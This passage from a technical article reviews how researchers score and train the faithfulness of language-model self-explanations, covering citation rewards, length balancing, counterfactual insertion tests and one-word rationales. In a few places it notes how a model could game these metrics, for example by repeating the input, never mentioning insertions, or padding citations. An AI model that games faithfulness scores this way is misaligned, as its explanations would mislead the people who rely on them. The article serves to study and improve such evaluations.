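In an additive model, the reward equals twice the comprehensiveness minus the null difference. If the ten tokens in the earlier example were sentences, with weights measured in log-probability, the reward would be −0.20 for C, 0.20 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.80 for the whole input.

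The reward first serves to choose between citations. The model proposes ten for each statement, of which about five are distinct, and the one with the highest reward wins. Chuang and colleagues exclude any candidate that cites more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained to cite. GPT-4o graded the citations for recall (how fully the cited text supports the statement) and precision (whether each cited passage really supports it). The grades below are for HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and the lengths are average tokens per citation over five datasets:

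| How the citation is chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest candidate | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest reward, cap of 256 tokens | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 84.5 |
| Highest reward, cap of 384 tokens | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Highest reward, cap of 512 tokens | 67.0 | 82.2 | 68.5 | 99.2 |
| Highest reward, no cap | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

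Choosing the longest candidate raises recall by 5.7 points, nearly as much as choosing by reward (6.4 points), but it lowers precision, while the reward raises it. With the cap at 256 tokens, citations are hardly longer than without selection, yet F1 still rises by 2.3 points, about half the gain under the standard cap. It is hard to attribute that half to length, and the rest may not come from length either, because a tight cap also rules out good citations for statements that rest on several sentences.

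GPT-4o grades whether the cited text supports the statement, not whether the model used that text, so the grades can't confirm that the citations are faithful. They are still a useful check because they penalise padding, which the reward does not.

### Length balancing

Selecting among ten candidates for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They used preference training, which makes a preferred version of a response more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred version had the citations with the highest reward, and the rejected version had the model's original citations.

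The preferred citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more instead of citing better. Length balancing removes this cue by matching the number of cited sentences in the two versions. Suppose the preferred response cites sentences 12, 13 and 20, and the rejected one cites only sentence 12. The procedure adds two random sentences from nearby, such as 5 and 18, to the rejected response. If the rejected response cites more sentences than the preferred one, the procedure randomly removes some of its citations. Training on 2,000 documents with questions gave these results, with grades again for HotpotQA:

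| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Without balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| With balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Training without balancing made the citations worse than they were before. On the benchmark, selecting by reward lengthened citations by about 12%, but training on such selections without balancing lengthened them by 83%.

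Even with balancing, citations became 27% longer. When the model was trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, the average length reached 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model drifts away from the collected examples and overfits to biases in them. One such bias may be toward length, because the balancing procedure matches sentences rather than tokens, and the preferred citations may contain longer sentences.

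The added sentences are also artificial mistakes. In another experiment, Chuang and colleagues made all the rejected citations by randomly shifting good ones, and F1 dropped to about 42. They attribute the drop to the difference between random shifts and the model's real errors. Balancing evidently works despite adding some artificial errors, probably because the rejected responses keep many of the model's own errors.

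### How many sentences to cite

Balancing teaches a model which sentences to cite, but not how many. Both versions in a pair cite the same number of sentences, so the model can't learn from the pair that citing two would be better than citing five.

The balancing procedure even discards evidence about how many sentences to cite. Suppose the original response cites five sentences and the selected one needs only two. This pair could teach the model to cite less, but balancing cuts the rejected response to two sentences and removes the difference. If the selected response instead cites three sentences where one would do, balancing pads the rejected response to three, so the model isn't penalized for the unnecessary sentences.

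The number of citations therefore depends on the model's earlier behaviour, a reward that favours more citations, and the cap. The choice of cap is as much about the product as about faithfulness. Raising the cap from 384 to 512 tokens slightly raises precision, slightly lowers recall and hardly changes F1.

A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each cited sentence, which SelfCite does not do. In the ten-token model, citing an extra item raises the reward by twice its weight, so a penalty of 0.12 would make the top four items the best citation, and a penalty of 0.30 would make it the top two. This gives a definite answer, but someone must first decide how large an increase in reward justifies giving the reader another sentence to read.

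### Models that explain themselves in words

Many self-explanations are free text, such as "The review praises the acting", and don't name a definite set of tokens. Researchers test them in several ways, not all of which perturb what the explanation mentions.

If a tester redacts the words that a model lists as important, a longer list means more perturbation, just as with comprehensiveness. If a tester instead inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it, the perturbation is one word however long the explanation is. Length affects this test only because a longer explanation is more likely to mention any given word. In a counterfactual explanation, the model rewrites the input to change its own prediction. The rewritten input is both the explanation and the perturbation, and a larger edit is more likely to change the prediction.

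In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran the insertion test on 75 models. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into classification problems and ran each model again. In one problem, a model had to decide whether a description of a teacher warning her students entailed, contradicted or was neutral toward the claim that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the new explanation mentioned the word. In another problem, inserting "greyish" before "building" changed the answer from "neutral" to "entailment", but the explanation did not mention it.

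Atanasova and colleagues introduced the simplest score, the Counterfactual Test, in 2023. It measures how often an explanation mentions the inserted text when the insertion changes the predicted class. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, which is the free-text equivalent of selecting the entire text as a rationale.

### Correlation and F-AUROC

The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures the correlation between whether an explanation mentions an inserted word and how much the insertion shifted the class probabilities. It therefore also counts insertions that made no difference. Siegel and colleagues propose a simpler version, phi-CCT, which replaces the size of the shift with whether the predicted class changed, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. Across their experiments, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores.

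Let h be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, f the share of other insertions they mention, and q the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then:

phi-CCT = √q × (h − f) / √((qh + f)(q(1 − h) + 1 − f))

Mentioning everything makes h and f equal, so it earns no credit. (Strictly, the formula then gives zero divided by zero, which researchers treat as zero.) But the score still depends on verbosity, and the direction of the effect depends on how often insertions matter. The figures below are invented:

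| | Concise | Verbose | Repeats the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential insertions mentioned (h) | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Other insertions mentioned (f) | 5% | 30% | 100% |
| Counterfactual Test | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| phi-CCT if 2% of insertions are influential | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0 |
| phi-CCT if 50% are influential | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0 |

Concise explanations score higher than comprehensive ones when influential insertions are rare and lower when they are common, even though the explanations behave the same way in both cases. With random words, influential insertions are usually rare. When the task was to spot which of two sentences defies common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model in the study's main example. That model scored higher on both correlations when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones.

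F-AUROC doesn't require choosing between the two styles. The tester asks the same model for explanations at five levels of detail, four with instructions ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no instruction about detail, and plots h against f for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points and the two corners that represent mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. It runs from 0.5, for a model whose mentions are unrelated to influence, to 1. A model that could produce both the concise and the verbose explanations in the table would score 0.85. One that always wrote concisely would score 0.73, and one that always wrote at length, 0.80. These scores don't depend on how common influential insertions are.

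F-AUROC, like an average over lengths, summarises a whole range of behaviour. It can show that one model separates influential from irrelevant words better than another, but not which level of detail a user should get. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models within a family scored higher, but that instruction-tuned models often differed from their untuned versions because they were at different points on the same curve, with one mentioning more of the input than the other.

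The insertion test has flaws that no scoring formula can fix. It looks for the exact inserted word in the explanation, so it misses synonyms and counts a statement that the word is irrelevant as a mention. It also undervalues redundant evidence, since adding "brilliant" to a review that already contains "superb" barely changes the prediction. Because the inserted words are always adjectives or adverbs, a model trained on the score could learn to list those and ignore everything else.

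### Training can also make explanations shorter

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models on such a test. A model earned a reward of 1 when it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that was not influential, and 0 otherwise. With natural data, a model could exploit this reward by never mentioning any insertions. If only 1.4% of them were influential, it would earn the reward 98.6% of the time. Cheah and colleagues therefore balanced the data so that half the insertions were influential, which limits any fixed policy to an average reward of 0.5.

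For inserted words, phi-CCT reached 0.536 with Llama and 0.404 with Qwen. The explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, and the models copied no more of the prompt than before. Length moved in the opposite direction from SelfCite because here an unnecessary mention is penalized as much as a missing one. Cheah and colleagues warn that the shorter explanations may omit context that people need. They also took the influence labels from the models before training, so part of the gain may come from the models' decisions moving closer to those labels.

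### Counterfactuals and the size of the edit

The link between more perturbation and a better score is especially clear in counterfactual explanations. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions from a few facts, such as a house's floor area and number of bedrooms, and then to change the facts to flip the prediction. They recorded each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they could find the smallest change that would have flipped it.

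When they weren't asked for small changes, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed more than they needed to. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room and floor. The explanations from this first set would look almost perfect if judged by success rate alone, but changing this much is like citing the whole document. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little, and the average success rate on income predictions fell from 97% to 36%.

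Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, therefore report both the flip rate, which is the share of edits that change the model's own prediction, and closeness, which is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and sentence pairs, and prompted them in three ways. They asked directly for a minimal edit, kept the original prediction in the conversation, or had the model list the decisive words first and then change only those.

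Closeness means little without the flip rate. The smallest Llama model, after listing the decisive words in film reviews, had a closeness of 0.826 but flipped only 3.5% of its predictions. Together, the two measures can rule out larger edits as the reason for a higher flip rate. Flip rates rose strongly with model size (a rank correlation of 0.87), and closeness also rose slightly (0.32), so the larger models did not flip more predictions by rewriting more of the text.

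The comparison between prompts is less clear. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words first gives smaller edits but lowers faithfulness. Two models on film reviews show why this is too simple:

| Model | Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Direct | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| Llama 8B | Lists words first | 0.935 | 0.864 |
| Qwen 72B | Direct | 0.940 | 0.780 |
| Qwen 72B | Lists words first | 0.829 | 0.887 |

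Listing the words first is better on both measures for Llama. For Qwen, it flips fewer predictions but makes smaller edits. One would expect fewer flips from changing less text, so the lower flip rate doesn't show that the model chose the wrong words. Listing the words first gave a higher flip rate than the direct prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the claim that it is less faithful holds mainly in comparison with the prompt that kept the conversation.

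### Explanations of one word

The strictest way to stop a model from naming extra words is to allow it only one. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this with two Tulu-2 models, already dated at the time, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. In the main version, a model classifies a text and names the most important word. The tester replaces that word with "[REDACTED]" and checks whether the prediction changes. Doi and colleagues discard explanations with the wrong number of words because a model that lists too many could pass unfairly.

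Each training example used the word whose redaction lowered the probability of the prediction most, found by redacting each word in turn. After training, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed rose from 12% to 30% on tweet sentiment and from 20% to 46% on sentence pairs. It fell from 25% to 20% on news topics, though the 13-billion-parameter model improved on all three tasks.

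The one-word limit keeps the maximum pass rate low, so 30% is better than it sounds. With two classes, if redacting some single word changes the prediction, redacting the word with the largest effect does too. In a sample of the training tweets, redacting that word changed the smaller model's prediction only 34% of the time, so no one-word explanation could have passed for most tweets. One likely reason is redundant evidence, as in the earlier OR case.

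Doi and colleagues then let the models name as many words as they liked. The pass rate rose from 12% to 22% for the untrained smaller model and from 30% to 45% for the trained one. These increases may come only from redacting more words. To check whether training still helped, the researchers grouped the explanations by length, from one word to five, and the trained models did better at every length. But each model chose its own lengths, so the five-word explanations from the two versions may concern different tweets. A fully matched test would compare explanations of the same length for the same tweets.
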